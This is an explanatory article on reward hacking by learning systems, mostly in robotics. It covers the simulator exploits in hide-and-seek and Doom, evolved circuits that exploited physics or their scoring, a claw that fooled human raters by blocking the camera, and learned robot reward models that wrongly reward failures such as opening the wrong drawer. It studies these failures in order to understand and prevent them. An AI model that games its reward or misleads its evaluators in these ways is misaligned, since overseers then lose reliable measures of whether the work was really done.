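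$$a = \frac{F}{m + M}$$

A person standing on a box cannot move it this way. To push herself forward, she must push the box backward with her feet, and if she is also holding the box, the two forces cancel and neither moves. The simulator pushed the seeker forward without pushing anything backward, so the seeker could move the box while standing on it. On the ground the same rule produced ordinary motion, so the flaw had no visible effect until a learner climbed onto a box and grabbed it.

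Other exploits relied on how MuJoCo handles contact. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the arena at the right angle to send it through the wall, where the seekers could no longer use it. The seekers learned that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle would launch them upward. The published descriptions do not give the exact cause, but it is probably the way physics engines handle overlapping objects. The engines calculate motion in short time steps, and objects may overlap slightly before the engine pushes them apart. If a learner forces an object deep enough into a wall, the engine may push it out on the wrong side or push it back hard enough to send it flying. Either result would require a precise and unusual push, but learners have many chances to find one over millions of games.

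The hiders learned to counter box surfing without any fix from the researchers. They locked every box before building their shelter, although teams of one or two often ran out of time. Baker and colleagues present surfing as one of six stages in the development of tool use, but later in the same paper they list it among unwanted behaviours that better environments should prevent. Both judgements make sense, because surfing was an inventive move in the game but no guide to what a robot might learn to do with boxes.

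### Flaws in learned simulators

Physics engines take a lot of work to write and can be slow to run. An alternative is a world model, a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what will happen after each action. A policy can then practise on the network's predictions instead of in the real environment. The network only approximates that environment, so it introduces errors that no programmer wrote and that reading the code won't reveal.

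In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) tried this with a scene from the video game Doom. The player moves from side to side while monsters across the room shoot fireballs. The reward was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute. They recorded 10,000 attempts with random actions, then trained one network to compress each image into 64 numbers and another to predict the next set of numbers and whether the player would die. The second network then served as the game. They used evolutionary search to adjust a very small policy, with 1,088 parameters, to survive as long as possible inside it.

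In the first experiments, the policy learned to move in a way that sometimes kept the monsters from shooting at all. When a fireball started to form, the policy moved so that it vanished. Neither is possible in Doom itself. The network simulating the game had learned only from random play, so its predictions were unreliable in situations that random play had rarely reached, and the search favoured policies that reached those situations. The policy could also read the network's internal memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to everything stored in the game engine.

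To remedy this, they made the imagined game less predictable. The network gives probabilities for several possible futures, and a setting called the temperature, $\tau$, controls how often it picks the unlikely ones. The usual method gives an outcome with probability $p$ a weight of $p^{1/\tau}$, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If a monster has a 10% chance of shooting at a temperature of 1, the chance rises to about 13% at 1.15. At 0.1 it falls to about 3 in 10 billion, so the monster practically never shoots.

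The researchers trained a policy at each of five temperatures, then tested each policy in the original game. The scores are averages, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Temperature in training | Steps survived in the world model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
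| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

The two policies with almost perfect scores in the world model had learned nothing useful, since they did no better in the real game than random actions, which survived for 210 steps. At the lowest temperature, the policy had little to do with its high score, because the imagined monsters did not fire whatever it did. The best policy, trained at a temperature of 1.15, beat the leading published score of 820, although its results varied widely between attempts. A temperature of 1.30 made the imagined game so hard that the policy learned less, but it played more consistently.

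The worst of the five policies had the highest score in the world model, so choosing the right temperature required tests in the real game.

Robot developers have a stronger reason than game researchers to practise in a world model, since physical attempts are slow and can break things. They record a robot's camera images and actions, train a network to predict the next images, and let the policy practise on those predictions before it runs on the robot. They can also use the network to compare finished policies without running each one on the robot. In their 2026 collection, Dharna and colleagues describe learned simulators as increasingly common substitutes for hand-written ones, but they still use the Doom learner to illustrate the danger of a policy exploiting a learned simulator.

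Better predictions reduce the danger but don't remove it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) argues that a safe world model has to rank policies by how well they actually perform, which is different from predicting accurately on average. For example, a model that overrates every policy by 10 points still ranks the best one first, but a model that overrates a single policy by 10 points and is right about the rest might rank that one first. The paper also proves that mistaken rankings are essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large enough.

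For tasks harder than the Doom scene, Ha and Schmidhuber recommend training in rounds. In each round, the policy runs in the real environment, and the researchers add the new recordings to the data and retrain both the world model and the policy. This should correct many of the world model's errors that the policy has come to rely on. If a policy has learned to extinguish fireballs in the world model, the new recordings will show fireballs hitting it. On a robot, each round takes machine time, and in the early rounds a policy trained on inaccurate physics controls real motors.

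### Do the tricks work on a real robot?

An exploit that depends on false physics usually stops working on hardware, because the event that earned the reward no longer happens. A real robot that tried to surf would climb onto a box, grab it and stay where it was. Because training had rewarded it for surfing, it may never have learned another way to reach the shelter. The behavior was reward hacking in the simulator, but on hardware it is an ordinary failure, because the reward falls along with the intended outcome.

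The hide-and-seek players exist only as simulated spheres, so nobody can directly test how their exploits would carry over to the real world. The Doom scores measure a similar transfer, with the original game standing in for the real world. At the lowest temperature, survival fell from almost a minute in the world model to about five and a half seconds in the game, a loss of 91%. Both environments were software, but the policy failed for the same reason that policies fail on robots, because it had adapted to features of the simulation that were missing outside it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites reports from as early as 1995 of policies that did well in simulation and badly in reality.

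An exploit of the scoring rule can also work outside the simulator, because it does not depend on false physics. A robot can turn over a real brick as easily as a simulated one, and a real boat can go round in circles. It is less clear whether the simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips could do the same in reality. Sliding is physically possible, but how well it worked might depend on the simulator's friction and on joints that never wear out.

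Engineers try to keep policies from depending on the details of one simulator by training them in many. In domain randomisation, the simulator draws new values for such things as friction, mass, motor strength and lighting, usually at the start of each attempt. The policy then has to do well on average:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right]$$

Here $\xi$ is one set of values, $p$ is the range of values the engineers draw from, and $J_\xi(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in a simulator with those values. The engineers hope the policy will respond to the real world as it would to one more variation of the simulator.

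Suppose that ordinary walking scores 100 in every version of a simulator, while exploiting the contact physics scores 200 when the floor has a certain stiffness and 20 otherwise. In a single simulator with that stiffness, the exploit scores higher than walking. If only one version in ten has that stiffness, the exploit averages (200 + 9 × 20) / 10 = 38, well below walking. But if six versions in ten have it, the exploit averages 128 and again scores higher, although it would fail in the other four and perhaps on the real floor.

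The temperature in the Doom experiment worked similarly, but it added randomness at every step instead of once per attempt. Too much variation can hurt performance. Raising the temperature from 1.15 to 1.30 reduced the score in the real game from 1,092 to 753. A robot that must cope with floors from ice to rubber may likewise learn a slow, cautious gait that suits none of them well.

Randomising a simulator does not prevent an exploit if every version contains the same flaw. Baker and colleagues heavily randomised the number of players and boxes, the shapes of the boxes, and the layout of the walls. The seekers still learned to surf, or ride on top of a box, because every version let them apply a force to themselves in mid-air. When the researchers reduced the randomisation, the learners reached fewer of the six stages, so variety in the arena seems to have helped them get as far as the exploit.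 To rule out surfing, the designers would have had to vary or correct the movement rule itself, which they had no reason to suspect until they saw a seeker do it.

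## What have learners exploited on physical machines?

People who retell stories of cheating robots often leave out whether the robot was real. Many of the stories appear in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a crowdsourced spreadsheet that held about 60 cases by DeepMind's count in April 2020. It lists a description, an author and a source for each case, but has no column for whether the case happened on hardware or in a simulator. The table below adds this information for ten cases involving robots or circuits.

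| Case | Setting | Method | What the search exploited | First source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip that told two tones apart | Physical | Evolutionary search | Stray couplings inside the chip | Paper, 1996 |
| Oscillator circuit that became a radio | Physical | Evolutionary search | Radio signals from nearby computers | Paper, 2002 |
| Lego robot that reversed along a line | Physical | Reinforcement learning | A reward that ignored the direction of travel | Paper, 2004 |
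| Vacuum cleaner that drove backwards | Physical, if the report is true | Probably reinforcement learning | A lack of bumpers at the back | Tweet |
| Arm that fooled a success classifier | Unclear | Reinforcement learning | Images unlike the classifier's training data | Blog post, 2019 |
| Claw that blocked the camera's view | Almost certainly simulated | Reinforcement learning | A single camera angle | Blog post, 2017 |
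| Arm that turned a brick over | Simulated | Reinforcement learning | Height measured at the wrong point | Paper, 2017 |
| Arm that moved the table instead of the block | Simulated | Reinforcement learning | A table that could slide | Bug report, 2018 |
| Four-legged robot that wedged a ball in its leg joint | Simulated | Evolutionary search | A rule that the ball must not drop | Blog post, 2017 |
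| Robot that flung a pancake as high as it could | Simulated | Not given | A reward for time off the ground | Web post, 2018 |

At most five of these cases took place on hardware, and the two described most fully involve circuits with no moving parts. Evolutionary search produced both circuits. Like reinforcement learning, it keeps whatever scores well, so either method can end up exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The next section covers a 2026 experiment with a physical arm and a drawer, which is not in the table.

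### A chip that needed its disconnected parts

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip that engineers can rewire by loading a new string of bits. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Thompson used evolutionary search to design a circuit directly on such a chip. He used a corner of the chip with 100 logic cells, whose functions and connections took 1,800 bits to specify. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, ideally by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

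The circuit had no clock or external timing parts. One cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, but a signal crosses a cell in a few billionths of a second. Many people thought the task was impossible.

Thompson started with 50 random strings of bits. He loaded each one onto the chip and played it ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in random order. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 places went to altered copies and combinations of strings, with higher-scoring strings more likely to be parents. The score was

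$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1 \sum_{t \in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2 \sum_{t \in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|$$

where $i_t$ is the output voltage added up over tone $t$, and $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the sets of 1 kHz and 10 kHz tones. A circuit scores well if its average output differs strongly between the two.

The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ prevent an exploit. A circuit that merely copies its input to its output, like a plain wire, cannot tell the tones apart and should score zero. But the instrument that added up the voltage responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. Thompson's values for the constants imply that the readings for a plain wire differed by about 0.7%. Without the correction, this error gave useless circuits a high enough score that the search got stuck on them. Thompson measured the error and set the constants so that a plain wire scored zero.

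The best of the first 50 circuits put out a constant 5 volts regardless of its input. After 3,500 generations, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson let the search run to generation 5,000, which took about 250,000 five-second tests, or two weeks of continuous testing.

To find out which cells the final circuit needed, he then traced the wires back from the output and found that only about half the cells had any path to it. In a separate test, he fixed cells at constant values and kept each change that did no harm. This left 32 cells that the circuit needed, some of which had no path to the output. Fixing one such cell severely damaged performance, although no neighbouring cell used the value it calculated. Two working connections passed through this cell, so it was not completely isolated, although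 retellings usually describe it as a disconnected gate. Thompson suggests that the cells with no path to the output affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

The chip really did distinguish the tones, so it did not hack its score. But it used physical effects that designers normally try to keep out of circuits, which made it sensitive to its surroundings. It worked perfectly across the 10°C range of temperatures that occurred during the search, but its output began to flicker when Thompson put a 60-watt bulb near the chip or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. He also loaded the final population onto a different part of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score there, although another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

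Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. This resembles domain randomisation, but it varies real hardware instead of a simulator.

### An oscillator that became a radio

Six years later, Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, described an experiment in which the score itself went wrong. Layzell was trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25 kHz. He built a board on which software could connect ten transistors in any arrangement through a grid of electronic switches. Engineers normally set an oscillator's rate with a capacitor, but Layzell deliberately supplied none.

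Networks of transistors almost never oscillate by chance, and the search made no headway in early experiments that rewarded only oscillation. Layzell therefore rewarded any output at all, even noise, to get the search started. This was a shaping reward, like the one Popov's team gave an arm for grasping a brick. The full score was

$$\text{fitness} = \begin{cases} a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr) & \text{if } f > 60 \text{ Hz} \\[2mm] a & \text{if } f \le 60 \text{ Hz} \end{cases}$$

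Here $a$ is the average strength of the output, $f$ is its average frequency and $k$ is a constant. The equipment took 20 readings, 100 microseconds apart, so each circuit had to perform for 2 milliseconds. $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest frequencies among those readings, and their ratio is 1 for a perfectly steady signal. The limit was 60 Hz because Layzell wanted to be sure that the equipment was detecting oscillation and not the hum of mains electricity, which is at 50 Hz in Britain.

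Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, accurate to within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They had apparently amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and an open switch with a very high resistance let the circuit respond to faint signals. Many of the circuits that did not oscillate were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when someone held a hand nearby.

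The radio signals earned a high score because they were steady enough during the 2-millisecond sample. If a stray signal drifted from 20 to 30 kHz over a tenth of a second, it would move by only 200 Hz in 2 milliseconds. The ratio of its lowest to highest frequency would then be about 0.99, almost as good as a perfect oscillator's. Over the full tenth of a second the ratio would be 0.67, so sampling for that long would have revealed the drift. But loading a circuit and letting it settle already took about 6 milliseconds, and the longer sample would have increased each test from roughly 8 milliseconds to 106.

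This is reward hacking in the ordinary sense, because a circuit that was not an oscillator got a high score. Retellings tend to simplify the result. *Specification Gaming Examples* says that the algorithm built a radio instead of an oscillator, but does not mention the ten runs that succeeded.

A few of the real oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, even though the power supply was heavily filtered. Reloading the circuit restored it, with the iron on or off, but only if the software set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell suspect that the circuit relied on an electric charge left behind by that sequence. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while he was measuring them, because they used the oscilloscope as a path to zero volts.

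Bird and Layzell were pleased with the radio because they were interested in how machines might develop senses that nobody had designed. They knew of only one earlier device that had done this. In 1958 Gordon Pask passed current through a dish of iron solution, where metal threads grew between electrodes, and he supplied more current whenever the device did what he wanted. In about half a day he trained it to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone, although he had not designed any part of it to hear.

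### A vacuum cleaner and a Lego robot

The most repeated story about a physical reinforcement learner is about a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. *Specification Gaming Examples* traces it to a tweet by a user called Custard Smingleigh, which reached the list through a Tumblr blog. Smingleigh had connected a neural network to the robot, rewarding speed and discouraging hits on the bumper sensors. The robot learned to drive backwards because it had no bumper sensors at the back.

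A simple version of such a reward is

$$r = v - \lambda\, b$$

where $v$ is speed, $b$ is 1 when a bumper is pressed and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty. Suppose the robot covers 3 metres in ten seconds and hits one piece of furniture on the way. With a penalty of 1, it earns 3 − 1 = 2 if it drives forwards and 3 if it drives backwards. The sensor works correctly in both cases. It is just in the wrong place to detect half of the collisions.

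The story is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The tweet gives no reward values, training time or algorithm, and the list includes no video of it. The set-up was possible. *RoombaNet*, a web page hosted by MIT's computer science laboratory, explains how to read a Roomba's sensors and drive it through its serial port, and its author used that connection to control a Roomba with a neural network.

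The Lego robot example is better sourced. In *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew (2004) ran Sarsa, a standard algorithm, on board a real robot and set it two learning tasks, with differing results. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the robot was rewarded for staying on a track and could turn left, turn right or move forward. Where the track curved, it learned to reverse along the straight section instead of following the bend. The list credits this example to Vamplew, so the description probably comes from the person who ran the experiment.

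Sarsa keeps an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the return the robot can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step it adjusts the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next situation and action, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. If staying on the track earns 1 per step and $\gamma$ is 0.9, a robot that never leaves the track, such as by shuttling back and forth on the straight, has a return of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. If the robot leaves the track one time in five when it tries the bend, and then earns nothing more, trying the bend is worth only 8.

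Vamplew had not given the robot a reverse action, but it went backwards by alternating left and right turns. This would work if, for example, each turn ran one wheel backwards while the other stood still. The two rotations would cancel, and the robot would move backwards at half the speed of its moving wheel. A designer who looked only at the list of actions would probably have concluded that the robot could not reverse.

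### Fooling a success classifier

The Roomba and the Lego robot could calculate their rewards from simple sensors, but an arm that must push an object onto a mark may have only a camera. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of scoring robot behaviour. It explains that a program can check directly whether a simulator's final state meets the goal, whereas engineers working with a real robot often have to infer success from imperfect sensor readings.

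A success classifier can supply the learner's reward. Engineers collect images of the finished task and of other situations, then train a network to tell them apart. The learner's reward is the network's estimate of the probability that an image shows success.

A 2019 blog post by Singh, quoted in *Specification Gaming Examples*, describes a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker. The learner found a peculiar way of moving the arm that made a classifier give a success probability of 1.0, although the object was not on the marker. The classifier had not been trained to reject failures that looked like this. It is unclear from the quoted passage whether the arm was physical or simulated, and the exploit would be possible with either.

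A classifier's high accuracy on ordinary images offers limited protection against reward hacking. Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts one in 10,000 of the images that a robot's random movements produce. A robot running ten-second episodes without pause completes 8,640 a day. If the classifier scores 100 images per episode, it will wrongly accept about 86 images on the first day, and training will make the movements that produced them more common.

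Engineers can respond by feeding the learner's own images back to the classifier as examples of failure. With equal numbers of goal images and learner's images, an ideal classifier would then output

$$D(x) = \frac{p_{\text{goal}}(x)}{p_{\text{goal}}(x) + p_\pi(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{goal}}(x)$ is how often image $x$ occurs among the goal images and $p_\pi(x)$ is how often the policy produces it. The peculiar arm position never occurs among the goal images, so its score falls to 0 and the exploit stops paying.

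The learner's successes also go into the set of failures. Suppose all the goal images look alike and 90% of the policy's images match them. A real success then scores 1 / (1 + 0.9), or about 0.53. That is higher than 0, so the reward still favors success. But if the arm pushes the object onto the marker and stops in a position that the goal images don't include, it scores 0 even though it completed the task.

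A person can sort out such cases by labelling some of the learner's images, ideally those with the highest scores, since any exploit the policy uses regularly should soon turn up among them. Wan and colleagues consider a person's verdict the label closest to the intended task, but also a laborious one to collect.

### The claw and the camera

Learners can also exploit human mistakes. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues tested a method that replaces the written reward function with human judgement. A person watches two short clips of the learner's behaviour and picks the one that looks closer to the goal, and the software infers a reward from many such choices. In one task, a robot claw had to grasp an object. Dharna and colleagues recount that the claw instead learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding the object.

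The trick worked because the raters saw the scene from only one angle. An image shows the direction of each point from the camera but not its distance. If the object is a metre away and the claw is 20 cm in front of it, the claw covers the object and looks 25% larger than it would if it were touching it. Raters who don't know how large the claw should look can easily miss the difference. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. A second camera at the side would also have shown the gap.

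The claw was almost certainly simulated. The abstract of Dharna and colleagues' collection refers to "physical manipulation tasks", which can give the opposite impression, but they later introduce the evolved radio by explaining that the constraints broken in all the preceding cases, including the claw, were inside software systems. The human raters were real, though, and a real claw could block a real camera in the same way.

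### More to exploit, but fewer trials

A simulator contains only the interactions its programmers put into it, so a simulated transistor can't pick up a radio signal unless somebody has programmed both the signal and the transistor's response. Bird and Layzell therefore argue that simulating the evolution of a new kind of sensor is practically impossible. When they simulated their oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit, the simulated versions did not oscillate. Even replacing the transistors in the real circuits with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%.

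Measurement is also harder on hardware. A robot has a limited number of sensors, each of which covers part of its body or surroundings and takes readings at intervals. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes one every 33 milliseconds, an interval more than 16 times the 2 milliseconds for which Layzell's equipment sampled each circuit.

However, a physical learner gets far fewer chances to find an exploit. The hide-and-seek players described earlier began surfing on boxes after about 380 million games. At 8,640 ten-second episodes a day, one robot would need about 120 years to play that many. Even the 250,000 tests in Thompson's experiment would take it 29 days, or twice that if someone had to spend ten seconds putting a block back after each episode.

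Thompson's chip was unusually convenient for this kind of search. No arrangement of its cells could damage it, and he worked on another project while the experiment ran. Robots wear out, and Wan and colleagues note that a single wrong action can damage one. Engineers therefore often supervise the training. In HIL-SERL, a system that Wan and colleagues describe, an operator takes over when the robot is about to make a mistake, and the learner trains on the corrections. The system reached near-perfect success on precise manipulation tasks within a few hours. An operator who interrupts odd behaviour may also stop an exploit before the learner has repeated it often enough for anyone to recognise it.

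Real conditions also vary, which makes delicate exploits less reliable. Thompson's circuit worked reliably only at temperatures like those in which it had evolved, and a robot that moves between rooms, floors and lighting conditions would have trouble using such a sensitive effect. Cruder exploits still work when conditions change. For example, a vacuum cleaner without rear bumpers can avoid the collision penalty in any room by reversing.

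The small number of documented cases is weak evidence that reward hacking is rare on physical machines. Short, supervised training runs on robots probably do produce fewer exploits than hundreds of millions of simulated games, but researchers also leave many exploits unpublished. Dharna and colleagues observe that accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning mostly circulate as anecdotes. An engineer who sees a robot arm exploiting its reward will probably stop it, correct the reward and report only the version that worked.

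## Can a learned reward model be trusted to judge a robot's work?

A hand-written reward covers a single task. The rule that rewarded Popov's arm for lifting a brick doesn't work for opening a drawer, so an engineer has to write a new rule and find its flaws. Robot developers now build policies that accept a written instruction and attempt many tasks. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, point out that the work of writing rewards grows with every task such a policy attempts.

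People could judge the attempts instead, but reinforcement learning needs many judgments. In a simulated experiment in *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), one training run for one task took 5,040 attempts. If a person took ten seconds to watch and label each attempt, labelling that run would take 14 hours.

Many developers therefore judge attempts with a reward model, a trained network that takes the instruction and images of an attempt and returns a score. It does the same job as the success classifiers described earlier, but one reward model is meant to cover many tasks.

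### From images and an instruction to a score

Most reward models start as vision-language models, which are networks that have learned from large collections of images and text and can answer questions about a picture. Developers can use one unchanged, by asking it how far the robot has got with its task, or train it further on recordings of robots. RoboReward and Robometer, both from 2026, were trained further on such recordings.

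RoboReward grades a robot's finished attempt at a task from 1 to 5. Most recordings of robots show successes, so its developers altered some to create examples of failure. According to Liang and colleagues, the developers cut some recordings short, which teaches the model to give partial credit, and paired others with an instruction for a different task, which teaches it to check the attempt against the instruction. They also included some real failures.

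The model does not have to commit itself to one grade. It gives a probability to each of the five, and Luo and colleagues turned these into a reward between 0 and 1:

$$r = \frac{1}{4}\left(\sum_{s=1}^{5} s\,P(s) \;-\; 1\right)$$

If the model gives grade 3 a probability of 0.1, grade 4 a probability of 0.3 and grade 5 a probability of 0.6, the average grade is 4.5 and the reward is 0.875.

For each frame of a video, Robometer estimates how far the task has progressed and the probability that the robot has succeeded. Given a pair of videos, it estimates which one people would prefer. *Robometer* (2026) uses these comparisons because it is often unclear how much progress a failed attempt has made, so training on progress alone makes poor use of failures. The training data contain more than a million recordings, some of them of failed or clumsy attempts.

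Luo's team gave Robometer eight evenly spaced frames from each attempt, along with an instruction such as "open the middle drawer". They used its success probability at the last frame as the reward for the whole attempt.

Policies can learn useful skills from a learned reward model's scores. DeepLearning.AI's *Better reward models for robots* summarises a test in which a robot had to place a toy on a towel. The robot succeeded in 50% of attempts after training on rewards from RoboReward, a specialised model, 10% after training on rewards from Google's more general Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, and 75% when a person assigned the rewards. For opening a drawer, the figures were 80%, 45% and 90%.

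### The price of a cheap verdict

Wan and colleagues think this gap is part of a general pattern. They compare ways of judging robots on two properties, availability and credibility. Availability covers how few resources a verdict takes, how early in an attempt it arrives and how often an engineer can get one. Credibility is how much we can learn about the task from a high score.

Wan and colleagues sort the judges into people, written rules, trained models, and signals that a policy computes about itself, such as its own uncertainty. A person's verdict is direct but slow. A trained model can judge every frame of every attempt with little effort, but its verdicts depend on how well it handles behaviour unlike its training data. A policy's uncertainty takes almost no effort to obtain, but it describes the policy and only indirectly the task. Across these groups, they find that verdicts become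 less credible as they take less effort and come earlier and more often, and they conclude that there is "no free checker".

The survey draws this pattern from many different systems, and no one has measured it as a curve. Written rules are an exception in simulation, where a program can read a drawer's exact position at every step. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that rules need few resources once the state of the scene is known.

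In one method for training a reward model with less human labelling, annotators watch recordings and draw curves of the robot's progress over time. A model trained on a small set of these curves then scores a much larger collection of recordings. Its scores become less reliable the more the new recordings differ from the ones the annotators saw. Reinforcement learning widens this difference because it changes the robot's behaviour towards whatever the model scores highly.

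### Do the scores agree with people?

The simplest test compares a reward model's scores with human judgements of the same videos, without any training. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, did this with recordings of physical robots from RoboArena, a project in which evaluators run several policies on the same task and score each attempt from 0 to 100. They measured how often a reward model ranked two attempts in the same order as the evaluator, excluding ties in the evaluator's scores. Random guessing would give 0.5 on this measure.

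The three models they tested agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs when the task was picking up and placing objects. Agreement fell as the tasks became more delicate, to between 52% and 62% on tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. When the models were wrong, they tended to score too generously. In one video from the team's laboratory, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high rewards. In another, two of the models kept raising their scores while nuts spilled beside the plate.

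Tian and colleagues blame the training data. Robot failures are slow and sometimes dangerous to collect, and researchers who train policies by imitation usually throw them away. Some developers create artificial failures by playing successful recordings backwards to teach a model what losing progress looks like, but Liang and colleagues note that real failures, such as dropping an object, don't look like a success in reverse. When Tian's team gave one of the models videos of real failures before it did the scoring, its scores agreed more closely with people's.

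Liang and colleagues built a larger test, RRM-Bench-1K, to find the cause of such errors. They collected 1,117 videos of physical robots carrying out 52 tasks, controlled by learned policies. They marked when each part of a task was completed or undone, and whether each camera's view showed enough to tell. They then ran 27 evaluators, including 19 specialised reward models, on the videos. In a successful attempt, movement, elapsed time and the desired result occur together, so a model could score well by tracking any of them. The team therefore built four sets of videos, which they call contrast suites, to separate these cues.

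| Suite | What happens in the video | What a sound evaluator would do |
|---|---|---|
| Action and effect | The robot makes the right movement without the result, such as wiping with an empty gripper | Score it below an attempt that achieves the result |
| Constraints | The robot handles the wrong object or uses the wrong destination | Score it below an attempt that follows the instruction |
| Persistence | The robot achieves something and then undoes it | Lower the score when the result is lost |
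| Visibility | The camera cannot see the decisive part of the scene | Report that it cannot tell, or become less certain |

The best evaluators were good at comparing finished attempts. Three of them, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, gave the highest final score to the video of the most complete attempt at a task in at least three quarters of cases, compared with less than half for a random choice. Among the 10% of videos that either Robometer or RoboReward scored highest, full successes were about twice as common as usual. Engineers can already use these models to select good recordings from a large collection.

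The evaluators were much worse at following an attempt as it unfolded. The researchers checked, second by second, whether an evaluator's score rose when the robot made progress and fell when it lost progress. The table gives results for several evaluators and for a control whose score depends only on elapsed time. The second column is the correlation between score and elapsed time in successful videos, which researchers have often used as a test of an evaluator's quality.

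| Evaluator | Correlation with elapsed time | Setbacks it detected | Share of its reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock only | 1.00 | 0% | None reported |
| Robometer-4B | 0.83 | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.81 | 4% | 21% |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.70 | 27% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given whole videos | 0.90 | 24% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given whole videos | 0.93 | 24% | 70% |

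The clock scores higher than every model on the standard test, although it uses no information about the task. RoboReward scores nearly as high but misses almost every setback, partly because its five grades are too coarse to register small changes. In one video, a robot putting books back knocked over the whole shelf. Five of the nine evaluators the researchers plotted lowered their scores, but two ended higher than before the shelf fell.

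The models found it especially hard to detect objects put in the wrong place. A dropped object looks like a setback, but an object placed neatly in the wrong bowl looks like progress to anyone who hasn't checked the instruction. Robometer and one other specialised model responded most clearly to wrong placements, but neither detected more than half of them. None of the 27 models could report that the camera had missed the decisive moment.

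### The same video in different words

Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning should not change a reward model's score. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with RoboRMBench, a benchmark that pairs 2,390 recordings of physical robots with 21,673 paraphrases of their instructions. Some paraphrases replace words with synonyms, some rearrange the sentence, and some describe the finished state instead of the action. Three language models checked that the meaning had not changed, and in a sample they caught 24 of the 25 faulty paraphrases that human annotators found.

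The models graded each video from 1 to 5 under every wording. The researchers counted a contradiction when a video received a failing grade (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing grade (4 or 5) under another. For example, one video received a 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and a 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

With the third kind of paraphrase, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite contradicted itself on 61% of the videos and GPT-5.1 on 30%. The two RoboReward models did so on only 9% and 11%, although they are smaller than most of the general models. Among trained models, then, a cheaper judge is not necessarily less credible. However, the comparison somewhat favours RoboReward, because its developers made the benchmark that supplied the videos and the five grades. Newer general models may also be more consistent, although neither a larger model nor explicit reasoning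 reliably helped in this test.

Contradictions between wordings can mislead a learner even if they average out over many videos, because a training run normally uses only one wording. An engineer who happened to choose the wording that produces overly high scores would reward failures throughout training.

### The wrong drawer

All these tests use recordings of someone else's policy. Training tests a reward model differently, because the policy changes in response to the scores. Luo and colleagues measured the effects of this in a preprint from October 2026.

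Their main task is to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. In most of the remaining failures, the robot achieves very little. The simulator records the positions of the drawers, so the researchers could sort every attempt without relying on the reward model.

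They began with a policy trained on demonstrations, without a reward model. In 512 test attempts, it opened the correct drawer 17.2% of the time and the wrong one 14.1% of the time. They then trained copies of it by reinforcement learning in the simulator, varying only the reward. As a control, some copies were rewarded using the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table shows how the rates changed, in percentage points.

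| Reward during training | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B's grade | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The training recipe published with Robometer | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| The simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

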